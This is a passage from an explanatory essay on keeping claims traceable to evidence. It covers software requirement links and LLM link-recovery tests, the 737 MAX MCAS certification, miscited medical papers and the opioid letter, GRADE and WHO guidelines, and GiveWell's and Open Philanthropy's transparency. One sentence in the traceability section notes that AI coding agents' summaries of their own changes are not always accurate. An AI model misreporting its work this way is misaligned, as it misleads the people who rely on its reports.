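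An employer would have to pay for that work. Suppose, using invented figures, that creating and maintaining the links for a program takes 300 hours and a typical change takes two hours without them. If links cut the time per change by 24%, each change saves just under half an hour, and it takes about 625 changes to recover the 300 hours. A small team might never make that many. For the software in a car's brakes, though, the extra correct solutions are worth far more than the time saved.

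### Fewer defects in open-source projects

*The benefits of traceability during software implementation* (Mäder, 2015) describes how Rempel and Mäder then studied medium-sized and large open-source projects. They divided each project into components and measured, for each one, how far the existing links would support a given development activity, such as working out what a change would affect. They compared this with the number of defects in the component and found a statistically significant relationship. Mäder concludes that traceability improves the quality of software as well as the speed of writing it.

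The experiment supports that conclusion better than the comparison of projects does. Developers who carefully record links probably also review one another's code and write more tests, and either habit could explain why their components have fewer defects. Rushing to finish a component before a release may also cause both poor links and bugs. Statisticians can adjust for factors they have measured, such as a component's size, but nobody has a good measure of how careful a developer is.

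Record-keeping could also distort the result in the opposite direction. Researchers can count only reported defects, and a team that records its links carefully may also report more of its bugs. Well-linked components would then look worse than they are, so the true relationship could be stronger than the measured one.

Mäder worked on both the experiment and the open-source study, so it would be good for other groups to repeat them. A company could run a stronger test by choosing half of its components at random, paying for complete links in those, and counting defects in both halves for two years.

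### What links cost

*TraceLLM* (2026) divides tracing into three jobs: creating links, updating them as the software changes, and checking that they are correct. All three take a lot of work, and people make mistakes in each.

Creating links after the software is finished is especially slow, because any requirement might relate to any file. The version of iTrust that researchers use for testing has 131 descriptions of what users do with the system and 226 code files, which makes 29,606 possible pairs. Only 286 of these are real links. Checking every pair for one minute each would take one person about 12 working weeks.

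Updating should take less work, since most changes affect only a few links, but it never ends. Developers also have other work with deadlines, and skipping an update usually does them no immediate harm. Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, write that developers often postpone these updates or skip them. As a result, the links in industrial projects are frequently missing, incomplete or out of date.

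Many teams add traceability links at the end of development, mainly because a regulator wants to see them. Rempel says that teams rarely plan traceability and often treat it as an afterthought. Links added this late can't have helped anyone write the software. The people adding them are trying to fill a table, so they may pick the test that looks closest to a requirement without asking whether it would catch a violation.

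According to Rempel, an analysis of documents that companies had sent to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to get medical devices approved found serious faults in almost all the submissions. Every company had tried to follow the FDA's guidance on traceability, but some links were missing, others were redundant, and some connected items at such different levels of detail that a reader could hardly tell why the links were there. The companies knew that a regulator would receive the documents, so the prospect of an audit was evidently not enough to produce good links.

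Certification can also discourage improvements, because reassessing a certified product costs so much that engineers may avoid changing it. Rempel calls this the "Big Freeze" problem. If the software doesn't change, its links to requirements and tests stay accurate, but it may be less safe than it could be.

### Can language models do the work?

Most of these costs would fall if a language model could find the links. Banerjee and colleagues tested GPT-5 on this task with three software systems whose true links people had already identified: iTrust, a tourism system called eTour, and the aerospace software Dronology.

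Earlier methods search for the files whose wording is closest to a requirement, then ask a model to judge each one. The search misses relevant files that use different words. In eTour, one requirement describes how a tourist leaves feedback about a site. Six files help implement it, but these methods found only the two with similar wording. GPT-5 can process all the code at once, so Banerjee and colleagues gave it every file and skipped the search.

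They also had copies of the model debate each other. One copy argued that certain files were linked to the requirement, another argued that certain files were not, and each then answered the other. A third copy acted as judge. The table gives averages across the three sets. "Inclusive" means they told the model to prefer a wrong link to a missed one.

| Method | True links found | Suggested links that were true |
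|---|---|---|
| Search first, then judge | 42.3% | 43.6% |
| Read all the code, cautious | 50.4% | 43.5% |
| Read all the code, inclusive | 80.9% | 17.8% |
| Debate, cautious | 60.2% | 35.8% |
| Debate, inclusive | 71.0% | 24.5% |

No method did well on both measures. The inclusive single model found four-fifths of the true links, but more than four-fifths of its suggestions were wrong. An engineer who checked all 1,499 links it suggested on Dronology would have confirmed 274, rejected 1,225 and still missed 119 true links. The debate halved the number of links to check but missed 195 of the 393 true ones.

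Banerjee and colleagues think the extra checking is often worthwhile, because an engineer can reject a wrong link but may never discover a missing one. That is reasonable for a team with no links, since checking 1,499 pairs is much less work than checking all 10,488. But a team that needs complete links for a safety argument would have to search for the missing links by hand, without knowing where to look.

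The experiment with 71 people also used iTrust, but its participants had links that somebody had prepared. Only about one in nine of the inclusive model's suggestions on iTrust was true, so developers who relied on them unchecked would spend most of their time in the wrong files. There is no reason to expect the same 24% saving from links of that quality.

Newer models may well do better, since these tests used a version of GPT-5 from August 2025. Some of the apparent errors may be real links that the people who prepared the answers overlooked.

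*ReqToCode* (2026) points out that all the recovery methods, from early text matching to language models, find links only after the code is written. It proposes building the links into the code itself. A developer who edited "allow_drive" would then see R12 beside it and find it harder to forget, though someone would still have to judge whether the new code satisfied R12.

AI is adding to the amount of code that needs links. In a 2026 Stack Overflow survey of 30,000 developers, cited by Banerjee and colleagues, about 66% used AI assistants or agents to write software. The code these tools produce usually has no explicit links to the requirements or prompts behind it. An agent could in principle record a link whenever it writes a function, which would take almost no extra work. But agents' summaries of their own changes are not always accurate, so people would have to check these links much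 as they check AI-written citations.

### The 737 MAX: an analysis of an earlier design

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both accidents, a faulty sensor set off software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS repeatedly moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, which pushed the aircraft's nose down.

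Boeing first designed MCAS to act only at high speed, in conditions that airline passengers rarely experience, and to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speed and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. These figures come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

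The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to review how it had certified the aircraft. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the report of this Joint Authorities Technical Review, shows how the safety analysis did not keep up with changes to the software.

| Version of the requirements | What happened |
|---|---|
| Revision C | Covered high speeds only; Boeing analysed the effects of failures |
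| Revision D | Boeing added low speeds during flight tests |
| Revision E | The FAA certified the aircraft with this version |

The reviewers found no documented safety analysis of MCAS after Revision C, so the software was linked to an analysis that was out of date. That analysis may have described the earlier design fairly, but passengers flew on aircraft with a different design. Boeing also failed to update its certification plans, and some of the documents it gave the FAA, to describe MCAS's expansion to low speeds.

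A reader could not easily have noticed this. Boeing was still sending the FAA new revisions of its flight control safety documents in November 2016 and January 2017, so the documents would have looked up to date. The description of MCAS was also spread across several documents, many of them revised versions of documents for the previous 737.

Boeing did not redo the analysis when it added low speeds, because it had decided that high speed was the critical case. This had some basis, since moving the stabiliser by a given amount has a stronger effect at high speed. But the new design could move it much further, and the argument also relied on what pilots would do.

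Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within about four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, or just over one degree in that time. Under the original limit of 0.6 degrees, each activation would have stopped after about two seconds, however slowly the pilot responded. Under the new limit it could continue for about nine seconds, so safety depended much more on the pilot responding within four. Boeing already had grounds to doubt that assumption, since one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had found the result "catastrophic".

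The assumption was also hard to trace. Boeing recorded its assumptions in internal documents called coordination sheets, outside the database it used to manage requirements. The Joint Authorities Technical Review saw no obvious way for engineers to learn that a design change had undermined an assumption. It also found that some requirements were not traceable at all.

At least one other decision seems to have relied on the old design. About three hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who had not heard about the redesign, agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

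Boeing denies that it kept the change from regulators. It told the committee that it had informed the FAA "on numerous occasions" that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff had watched the new version in flight tests. The committee accepted that some communications had included the change, but found that Boeing had given it little emphasis. In a review drafted after the first crash, the FAA found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no "noncompliances". If the FAA was right, a manufacturer could get an aircraft certified on an outdated safety analysis without breaking a rule.

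Better traceability software could have marked the analysis as suspect as soon as Revision D appeared. But Boeing had already considered whether the low-speed change required a new analysis and decided that it didn't, so a warning might have led to the same decision. Requiring someone outside the company to approve that decision would have been more useful. The FAA originally kept the right to approve the stabiliser's safety analysis, but in December 2016 it handed that right to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf.

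## Medicine: citations in papers and graded evidence in guidelines

Aviation regulators assign someone to approve a safety analysis, though that person may work for the manufacturer. Medical journals expect authors to support factual statements with references, but few editors or reviewers open the sources. Panels that write treatment guidelines follow a much stricter rule. They must show the evidence behind each recommendation and rate how certain that evidence is. Medicine therefore lets us compare a light rule with a demanding one in the same field.

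### How often medical citations are wrong

In 1985 De Lacey and colleagues compared statements in major medical journals with the sources cited for them. One statement was that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but the sources did not mention the syndrome. Another referred to "42 patients", but the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Auditors would call the Korsakoff citation a major error because the sources do not support the claim at all. They would call the miscounted patients a minor error.

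Dozens of similar audits followed. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 of them. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) added 18 more, for a total of about 32,000 citations and references. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| | 2015 analysis | 2025 analysis |
|---|---|---|
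| Any error | 25.4% (19.5–32.4%) | 16.9% (14.1–20.0%) |
| Major error | 11.9% (8.4–16.6%) | 8.0% (6.4–10.0%) |
| Minor error | 11.5% (8.3–15.7%) | 7.8% (5.7–10.5%) |

The error rate is lower in the 2025 analysis than in the 2015 one because the two calculated it differently, so the drop doesn't show that authors have become more careful. The 2015 analysis mostly divided the number of errors by the number of works in the reference lists. The 2025 analysis divided it by the number of times the papers cited those works, which is larger because papers cite each work about 1.56 times on average.

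Suppose a paper lists 50 works, cites them 78 times and gets 13 of those citations wrong. Its error rate is 26% by the old method and 17% by the new one. Either method implies about six major errors in a paper of this size. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the 28 older audits with the new method, they got 17.0%, almost the same as for all 46. They found no improvement since the 1980s.

Total error rates in individual audits ranged from 7% to 83% in the 2015 analysis. Some of this variation reflects the auditors' judgement. In one audit that measured agreement separately, reliability was only 0.26 for minor errors, where 1 is perfect, so the figures for major errors are probably more trustworthy. Another recalculation, *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, put the total at 14.5% for original research papers.

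At a major error rate of 8%, a reviewer who checked 20 random citations against their sources would find at least one major error about four times in five. The rate has stayed the same for 40 years, which suggests that few reviewers do this, or that journals do little when a reviewer finds an error.

Nobody knows how much harm the errors do. In an earlier study, Baethge judged 21% of wrong citations highly important to the paper's message and 74% of intermediate importance. But a claim with a bad citation can still be true. Baethge and Jergas think many errors are innocent, for example when authors revise a manuscript and forget to update its references. Error rates were only slightly lower in more influential journals.

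Authors have been told for decades to read a paper before citing it, not to rely on the abstract, and to put each reference next to the claim it supports. As this hasn't worked, Baethge and Jergas suggest that journals could ask authors to sign a statement that their citations are correct. They also recommend telling authors that editors will carry out spot checks. Lerner and Tetlock's findings favour the spot checks, because authors would know about them while writing but would sign the statement only after they had finished.

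### Five sentences about opioids

In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a five-sentence letter from Porter and Jick, who had examined hospital records. Among 11,882 patients treated with opioids, they found four well-documented cases of addiction in people with no history of it, or about one in 3,000.

In 2017 researchers in Toronto, led by David Juurlink, searched for every later paper that cited the letter and found 608. According to Inverse, 439 of them (72%) used it to support the safety of opioids. The Washington Times (2017) reported that 491 (81%) did not mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital. CBS News quoted one of the bolder claims: "This pain population with no abuse history is literally at no risk for addiction."

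The letter existed and reported very little addiction, so a hurried checker might have passed most of these citations. But they lacked a warrant for applying the letter to chronic pain. An author who does so has to assume that people who take opioids during a short hospital stay are like people who take them for months at home, and Porter and Jick had offered no evidence for that. Juurlink also pointed out that hospital databases in 1980 were too limited to rule out further cases of addiction, including any discovered after patients went home.

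Four-fifths of the papers that cited the letter left out the words "in hospital", which would have shown careful readers the gap. Inverse's article about the miscitations repeated the mistake by summarising the letter as a claim about patients with chronic pain.

Citations of the letter rose sharply after the opioid OxyContin went on sale in 1995. Juurlink's team believed that the miscitations had contributed to the North American opioid crisis by reassuring doctors about addiction. Juurlink called the letter the key piece of literature that helped manufacturers persuade doctors. WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers* reported that Jick regretted the letter's part in the crisis.

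This is plausible, but a count of citations can't measure it, because the crisis depended on what doctors prescribed, and doctors heard from sales staff as well as journals. In 2007 OxyContin's manufacturer and three of its executives pleaded guilty to charges that they had misled regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction. A company willing to do that might have found another reassuring source if the letter had never appeared. Still, anyone who opened the letter in those 37 years could have found the problem in a minute or two.

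### How a belief gains authority without evidence

In 2009 the neurologist Steven Greenberg published a study of how citations had spread one belief through a field. The belief was that beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also damages muscle in people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. Greenberg mapped the papers that discussed this belief, with lines showing which papers cited which.

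Greenberg's conclusions, quoted in *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, describe several ways the belief had gained unwarranted authority. Suppose, for example, that one laboratory reports that a protein may damage muscle, and two others find no sign that it does.

- **Citation bias:** later authors cite the first laboratory and ignore the other two.
- **Amplification:** ten review articles repeat the finding without adding any data, and the next author cites all ten. Readers see 11 references, but only one experiment supports the belief.
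- **Invention:** a reviewer changes "may damage" to "damages" and cites the original paper, so a hypothesis has become a fact without any new evidence.

Only the last of these necessarily involves a citation error. An author can cite selectively, or cite ten reviews in place of one experiment, while describing every source accurately. Amplification is the same problem as citing ten intelligence reports that all came from Curveball. Baethge and Jergas did not look at selective citation, so their error rates don't measure it.

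*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar map for surgery to remove tumours that have spread from the bowel to the lungs. The map covered 51 follow-up studies and the papers on bowel cancer that they cited, 72 papers in all. The studies cited one another heavily, but an article that questioned whether the operation worked received only two citations.

Such a map can't prove bias by itself, because authors may ignore a paper for being weak. Somebody has to read the neglected papers and compare them with the often-cited ones. The people who drew the lung map were also sceptical of the operation, and its supporters might judge the neglected article differently.

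*Micropublications* proposes that authors cite a particular claim in a paper instead of the whole paper. Software could then trace the claim through a chain of reviews to the original data, and readers would see that 11 references led to the same experiment. This would make amplification much easier to spot, but someone would have to create and maintain all the links, as in software engineering.

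### How GRADE rates evidence

More than 110 organisations that write medical guidelines use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), according to *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*. A GRADE panel starts with a precise question that names the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes that matter. It then relies on a systematic review, in which researchers use a written method to search for all the relevant studies, which makes studies that found nothing harder to ignore.

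For each outcome, such as deaths or side effects, the panel rates how certain the evidence is.

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very probably close to the estimate |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate, but could be substantially different |
| Low | The true effect may well be substantially different |
| Very low | The true effect is probably substantially different |

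Evidence from randomised trials starts as high, because chance decides who gets the treatment. Observational studies start as low, because patients who receive a treatment may differ from other patients in ways that nobody has measured. The panel can then lower the rating for any of five reasons:

- **Risk of bias:** the studies had flaws, for example because the people judging the results knew who had received the drug.
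- **Inconsistency:** the studies disagree with one another.
- **Indirectness:** the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the panel's question.
- **Imprecision:** there were too few patients to estimate the effect closely.
- **Publication bias:** researchers have probably left unfavourable studies unpublished, which is a particular worry when all the trials are small and industry paid for them.

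A panel that applied this list to the 1980 opioid letter would have had to consider how directly its evidence applied to chronic pain. The letter covered brief treatment in hospital, not months of use at home, so the rating for chronic pain should have been very low.

*Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a panel can also raise the rating of well-conducted observational studies, mainly when the effect is very large or there is evidence that it grows with the dose. Certain harms are a special case, because only treated patients can suffer them. One study followed more than 97,000 people after a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, and found bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and a perforated bowel in 0.85 per 1,000. It needed no comparison group because these events hardly ever happen on their own within a given month. Guyatt and colleagues regard such evidence as high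 certainty.

The ratings still depend on judgement. Guyatt and colleagues describe three reviews in which a study needed one, two and three serious flaws respectively to be classed as having a high risk of bias. Guyatt and colleagues think a threshold of one or two would be reasonable, but accept that nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to an actual bias. GRADE's designers expected panels to make such judgements and wanted them written down so that others could challenge them.

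### From evidence to recommendation

The overall evidence rating for a recommendation is the lowest rating among the outcomes the panel considers critical. If the evidence that a drug saves lives is rated high but the evidence on a critical side effect is rated low, the overall rating is low.

The panel then weighs the benefits against the harms, using what it knows about patients' preferences. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) also asks panels to decide the smallest difference patients would consider important, and to state the values behind each recommendation. Cost, feasibility and fairness can matter too, especially in public health.

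Finally, the panel grades the recommendation as strong or conditional. A strong recommendation implies that all or nearly all well-informed patients would choose the treatment. A conditional one implies that most would, but a minority would reasonably decline. A panel that is unsure how large the benefits and harms are can seldom be sure which is greater, so low-certainty evidence should normally lead to a conditional recommendation.

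A World Health Organization (WHO) guideline on abnormal cervical cells, which can turn into cancer, shows what readers get from this process. The panel had to decide whether to recommend cryotherapy, which destroys the cells by freezing them.

| Step | What the panel recorded |
|---|---|
| Question | Cryotherapy or no treatment, for women whose abnormal cells a laboratory has confirmed |
| Benefit | Very high expected benefit from preventing cervical cancer |
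| Harms | Risk of miscarriage and infertility apparently similar to the general population's; effect on the spread of HIV unknown, but no sign of an increase |
| Certainty | Very low |
| Recommendation | Strong, in favour of cryotherapy |

The last two rows conflict, as the panel acknowledged in its explanation. Alexander suggests two explanations for the decision in a doctoral thesis on WHO's use of GRADE, *Clinical practice and public health guidelines* (2015). The panel may not have considered the possible harms critical, or it may have been confident enough that they wouldn't happen. If it was confident, the evidence arguably deserved a better rating than "very low".

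Readers can't tell which explanation is right, but they can see exactly where to direct their questions. A sentence with a footnote to a cryotherapy study would not have shown them that.

### What changed at the World Health Organization

WHO's advice influences health policy around the world, particularly in poorer countries. By 2003 WHO had written its own "Guidelines for Guidelines", but it had no effective way to enforce them. In 2005 it asked its research advisers how to make better use of evidence, according to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* (Oxman, Fretheim and Schünemann, 2006), which introduces a series of reviews. One of those reviews examined 62 WHO documents indexed as guidelines in 2005. Only two reported a systematic review, and fewer than 40% included any references.

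Most of these documents would therefore have failed even the weakest rule, which requires only that a writer cite something. Staff said in interviews that some departments had used background papers without publishing them, while others had relied on the experts present for evidence. Research published in 2007 found that WHO's recommendations came mainly from expert opinion and rarely from systematic methods.

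WHO responded that year by creating a Guidelines Review Committee, which meets monthly and examines each guideline twice, once as a plan and again before publication, according to *Implementation plans included in World Health Organisation guidelines*. The committee also promoted GRADE, which WHO had officially adopted in 2003 but seldom used.

*World Health Organization Guideline Development* (Sinclair, Isba and colleagues, 2013) compared ten guidelines that the committee had approved with ten older ones from the same departments. On a standard checklist that converts assessors' scores into percentages, the average score for rigour rose from 30.7% to 68.3%, and the score for independence from funders and conflicts of interest rose from 20.9% to 73.6%. Seven of the ten pairs improved substantially, while the other three improved little or got worse.

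The assessors knew which guidelines were new, which may have made them more generous. But many of the older guidelines had almost no description of their methods, while the newer ones usually had a fairly complete one, and generosity would have little effect on that difference. Three recent documents that had not gone through the committee scored about as badly as the old guidelines, so general progress over time probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. The assessors could not use the checklist to judge whether the recommendations were right.

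Some departments avoided the committee. The committee's representatives told Sinclair and colleagues that groups would call a guideline a "policy brief" or a "meeting report" so that the rules would not apply. One director called the process a "monstrous bureaucracy". Others had feared the "guideline police" but had come to value their help.

### Strong advice on weak evidence

With more of the evidence visible, researchers could check whether WHO's recommendations matched it. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014), an audit by Alexander and colleagues, covered guidelines from 2007 to 2012. Only 43 of WHO's 116 guidelines had used GRADE to rate both the evidence and the recommendations. Those 43 contained 456 recommendations, including 289 strong ones, of which 160 (55%) were based on evidence of low or very low certainty.

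GRADE allows strong recommendations on weak evidence in five situations. Alexander's team found examples of three of them at WHO:

- A treatment might save lives in a deadly illness, such as certain antibiotics for drug-resistant tuberculosis.
- Two treatments seem to work equally well and one is clearly safer or cheaper. For bleeding after childbirth, WHO preferred the drug oxytocin to several alternatives for this reason.
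- A treatment might do catastrophic harm. WHO advised against intermittent tuberculosis treatment for children in places where HIV is common.

The other two situations are a certain harm with an uncertain benefit, and a choice between equally effective treatments when one may be more dangerous. Alexander and colleagues then classified all 160 recommendations.

| Judgement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
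| One of the five exceptions applied | 25 | 16% |
| The panel had rated the evidence too low | 33 | 21% |
| Good practice that needed no GRADE rating | 29 | 18% |
| The recommendation should have been conditional | 73 | 46% |

The panel had, for example, underrated the evidence for its advice to offer HIV testing to couples together, which a randomised trial had found reduced unprotected sex. The good-practice group included advice to separate people with tuberculosis symptoms from other patients. No study had compared separating these patients with not separating them, but there was strong evidence that symptoms help identify the disease and that isolation limits its spread.

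Alexander accepted that strong advice was appropriate in both of these groups and in the exceptions. The figure of 55% therefore makes the problem look larger than it was. The concern is the 73 recommendations that should have been conditional, about a quarter of all the strong ones. One of them was to massage the uterus to treat bleeding after childbirth, although the evidence was very weak and massage might delay more effective treatment.

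The audit also found that for 89 of the 160 recommendations, neither the recommendation nor the surrounding text made clear what the panel was comparing the treatment with. Readers therefore could not properly judge whether the evidence supported the recommendation, since evidence that a treatment is better than nothing does not support choosing it over another treatment.

Like WHO, other organisations make strong recommendations on weak evidence. Alexander cites an earlier study which found that 59% of strong recommendations from the Endocrine Society, a group of hormone specialists, had low-certainty evidence. *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* reports many similar cases in American guidelines on heart disease and cancer. The organisations behind these guidelines rely on expert consensus when good evidence is lacking. Using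 the label "consensus" seems to have allowed panels to be less disciplined, much as calling a guideline a policy brief does.

### The panels' defence

Alexander interviewed 13 people who had helped write these WHO guidelines. They generally liked GRADE but gave several reasons for overriding it. Some feared that governments would ignore a conditional recommendation, or said that health ministries needed clear advice. Some were reluctant to sound doubtful about a practice that doctors had followed for years. Others were confident that a treatment worked, whatever its official rating.

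A strong recommendation can be justified even when the evidence for it is rated weak. *Addressing Challenges When Applying GRADE to Public Health Guidelines* describes situations in which panels have made such recommendations. In one, a practice is already so widespread and apparently harmless that nobody has much reason to run a trial, as with WHO's advice to let women who are planning a pregnancy manage their own folic acid supplements. In another, people need something so obviously that proof of its effects seems secondary, as with decent living conditions for health workers in rural areas.

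*Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, an analysis of a set of national guidelines, likewise argues that panels sometimes need to look beyond the quality of the studies. In some fields nearly all the evidence is of low certainty, and a panel that never made a strong recommendation there would give doctors little help.

Alexander concedes that the panels may sometimes be right and GRADE wrong, particularly if observational studies deserve more trust than GRADE gives them. Gordon Guyatt, who helped to develop GRADE, supervised the thesis and co-wrote the audits. The audits measured whether panels had followed GRADE's rules, but no one checked whether patients did worse when panels broke the rules.

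The fear of being ignored is a weaker defence for calling advice strong. A strong recommendation means that a health ministry needn't consider the matter further, and a poor country that acts on it may take money from something that works better. If panels call their advice strong to get attention, ministries can no longer use the label to tell which advice has good support. Researchers could test how officials respond by giving them the same recommendation with different labels. If officials do ignore conditional advice, clearer wording would be a better remedy than overstating the evidence.

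Some of the pressure came from inside the meetings. Panel members described senior experts who dominated the discussion and colleagues who stayed quiet because they didn't understand the method. In separate interviews, GRADE specialists who had worked with WHO panels also blamed financial and other conflicts of interest. An evidence table can't prevent this, but it leaves a record that outsiders can question.

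### The cost of grading, and a simpler version

Interviews by Sinclair and colleagues show how departments handled the extra work, though the study did not measure how much time or money the new process took. Some directors hired skilled staff or brought in outside specialists. Other departments depended on one or two skilled people, or turned to a review committee that was already overstretched. Staff also resented having to find evidence for advice that seemed like common sense.

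Using GRADE also takes up panel members' time. One of Alexander's interviewees said that a panel could spend a whole afternoon just learning what GRADE was. For a panel of 15, a four-hour afternoon would use 60 hours of expert time. Another interviewee complained that formulating the questions took longer than reviewing the evidence.

*Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) acknowledges that GRADE's instructions were spread over 20 years of articles, some of them out of date. Guyatt and colleagues therefore published Core GRADE, a shorter version set out in seven articles in the medical journal *The BMJ*.

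Core GRADE keeps the four ratings and the main reasons for changing them, but simplifies the steps in between. For example, users class each study as having either a low or a high risk of bias. Guyatt and colleagues also favour simpler checklists for finding flaws in studies. Research teams had often misused one of the more elaborate checklists, and agreement between users of another was low.

The simpler version should reduce training time and honest mistakes, such as the 33 cases in which WHO panels rated their evidence too low. It will do less about panel members who understand the rules but override them because they fear that governments will ignore conditional advice. A reader who replied to *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, Hultcrantz and colleagues, 2025) worried that people often use GRADE to make flawed studies look credible instead of examining them rigorously.

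Core GRADE is also narrower in purpose than the full system. It covers comparisons between treatment options and recommendations for individual patients (Guyatt 2025, *Core GRADE 1*). A WHO panel deciding whether governments should pay for better housing for rural nurses would still need the longer guidance.

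## GiveWell and Open Philanthropy: the price of writing the evidence down

The studies of World Health Organization panels leave it unclear how much work grading evidence takes. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy have been fairly open about the burden of explaining their decisions. GiveWell researches charities, mostly in global health, and tells donors where to give. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell and became Coefficient Giving in 2025, mainly advises the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna on their giving. Both started out explaining most of their decisions in detail. GiveWell still tries to, but Open Philanthropy stopped trying in 2016.

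### Readers who check one claim

GiveWell supports its statements of fact with links and footnotes. According to its *Our Approach to Transparency*, readers can assume that a statement without either has no further support. This lets readers quickly tell a sourced fact from a judgement.

In an early post that Open Philanthropy later republished, GiveWell doubted that any reader checked most of its claims, but thought readers commonly checked one now and then and used the result to decide how far to trust the rest. GiveWell can't predict which claim a reader will pick, so all of them have to be sound. If 1% of the claims on a page are wrong and 100 readers each check two at random, each reader has a 2% chance of finding an error, but there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will.

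Readers tend to check claims that surprise them or conflict with what they already believe, so they are better at catching implausible errors than plausible ones.

To prepare for these checks, GiveWell began asking a staff member who had not worked on a page to confirm that each statement had appropriate support. It did this for most pages but generally not for blog posts. This vetting can miss errors of judgement. In 2014 a fairly new analyst updated a report on cash transfers and changed one of its conclusions, and a summer analyst vetted the page. After publication, a colleague who had worked on the earlier version noticed that the new conclusion misstated GiveWell's view, according to GiveWell's online list of its mistakes. On another occasion, a charity pointed out a spreadsheet error that had led GiveWell to recommend giving it $100,000 too much.

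GiveWell also invites criticism from strangers. In 2022 it ran a contest for critiques of its cost-effectiveness estimates, and GiveWell received 49 entries.

### Saying how much you know

GiveWell's review of the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, had 125 endnotes, many with quotations or calculations. It also included archived copies of most sources. Luke Muehlhauser (2017), a researcher at Open Philanthropy, thought this much documentation wasn't worth the effort for most analysts. He wrote a guide to getting some of the benefit with less work, an approach he called "reasoning transparency".

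Muehlhauser wants to help readers work out how much a document should change their minds. He advises writers to open with their main conclusions, each linked to the section that argues for it, and to say which considerations matter most. He also advises them to state, for each major claim, how confident they are and what kind of support they have. He lists 17 kinds of support, which writers can combine. The table shows five, with invented examples of how a writer might describe them.

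| Kind of support | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Careful reading of studies the writer can assess | "I read all six trials in full" |
| A quick skim of such studies | "I skimmed the trials and did not examine their methods" |
| Expert opinion the writer can't easily assess | "Two engineers told me this, but I can't judge whether they are right" |
| A vague impression | "This is my impression from a few conversations" |
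| A forgotten source | "I don't remember where I read this, but it should be easy to verify" |

In a report on insomnia, Muehlhauser wrote "Supposedly (I haven't checked)" before a claim that one way of measuring sleep agrees well with laboratory recordings. He had seen the claim in review articles but had not looked at the studies behind them. If he had only cited the reviews in a normal footnote, readers would not have known that he hadn't checked the studies.

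The manager's launch memo could use the same advice. Its sentence "Tests show the system cannot do X" might become:

> The system probably cannot do X, though I think there is about a 15% chance that it can. My main evidence is one in-house test, on which the system scored 40% (test report, page 14). I have read the results but have not checked how the testers marked the answers. An earlier test supposedly gave a similar result, but I haven't seen the report.

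The manager has done no extra research, but the chief executive now knows that the claim depends on one test and that the marking needs checking. The new version still doesn't explain why the score supports the claim. If the launch depends on this claim, admitting that nobody has checked the marking isn't enough.

Muehlhauser also recommends that writers describe how they reached a conclusion, even when the description is unflattering. In a report on which animals are conscious, he gave a probability for each species and a table of relevant factors. He explained that the probabilities came from intuition and that he had filled in the table afterwards. Writers can't report influences they don't notice, but they can at least say whether the reasons or the conclusion came first.

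Muehlhauser based the guide on his own experience and did not test whether readers of such documents make better judgements.

### Why Open Philanthropy stopped explaining every grant

Until September 2016, Open Philanthropy published a detailed explanation of most of its grants. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, announced that it had stopped.

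One reason was staff time. Karnofsky had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about why risks from advanced AI deserved philanthropic money, and many colleagues had helped. The posts still gave only an outline, because his view came from long conversations with experts in several fields. GiveWell looks for charities that it can justify recommending with public information readers can verify. Open Philanthropy had dropped that condition to make riskier grants, which were harder to explain. Readers who saw only part of the case sent few useful criticisms.

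Published explanations could also damage Open Philanthropy's reputation. Karnofsky worried that some people would see its work on AI as alarmist and hostile to technology, while others would see it as obsessed with technology. In policy work, opponents could read about a grantee's plans and prepare for them.

Grantees also had reason to worry, because a funder can hardly discuss its own results without discussing theirs. GiveWell's early post says that the wording of some pages took weeks or even months to negotiate. Good charities may decide not to apply to a funder that publishes charities' weaknesses.

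Karnofsky argued that near-complete explanation suits GiveWell because GiveWell exists to advise the public, and donors have more reason to follow advice they can check. Open Philanthropy's job was to give money away as well as possible, and its main donors could ask its staff for any details they wanted.

This is a good argument about trust, but a weaker one about catching mistakes. A private funder can be wrong as often as a public adviser, and outside readers might notice its errors. Karnofsky answered that Open Philanthropy got most of its useful criticism from specialists. That is plausible, although specialists who hope for a grant may be reluctant to criticise the funder.

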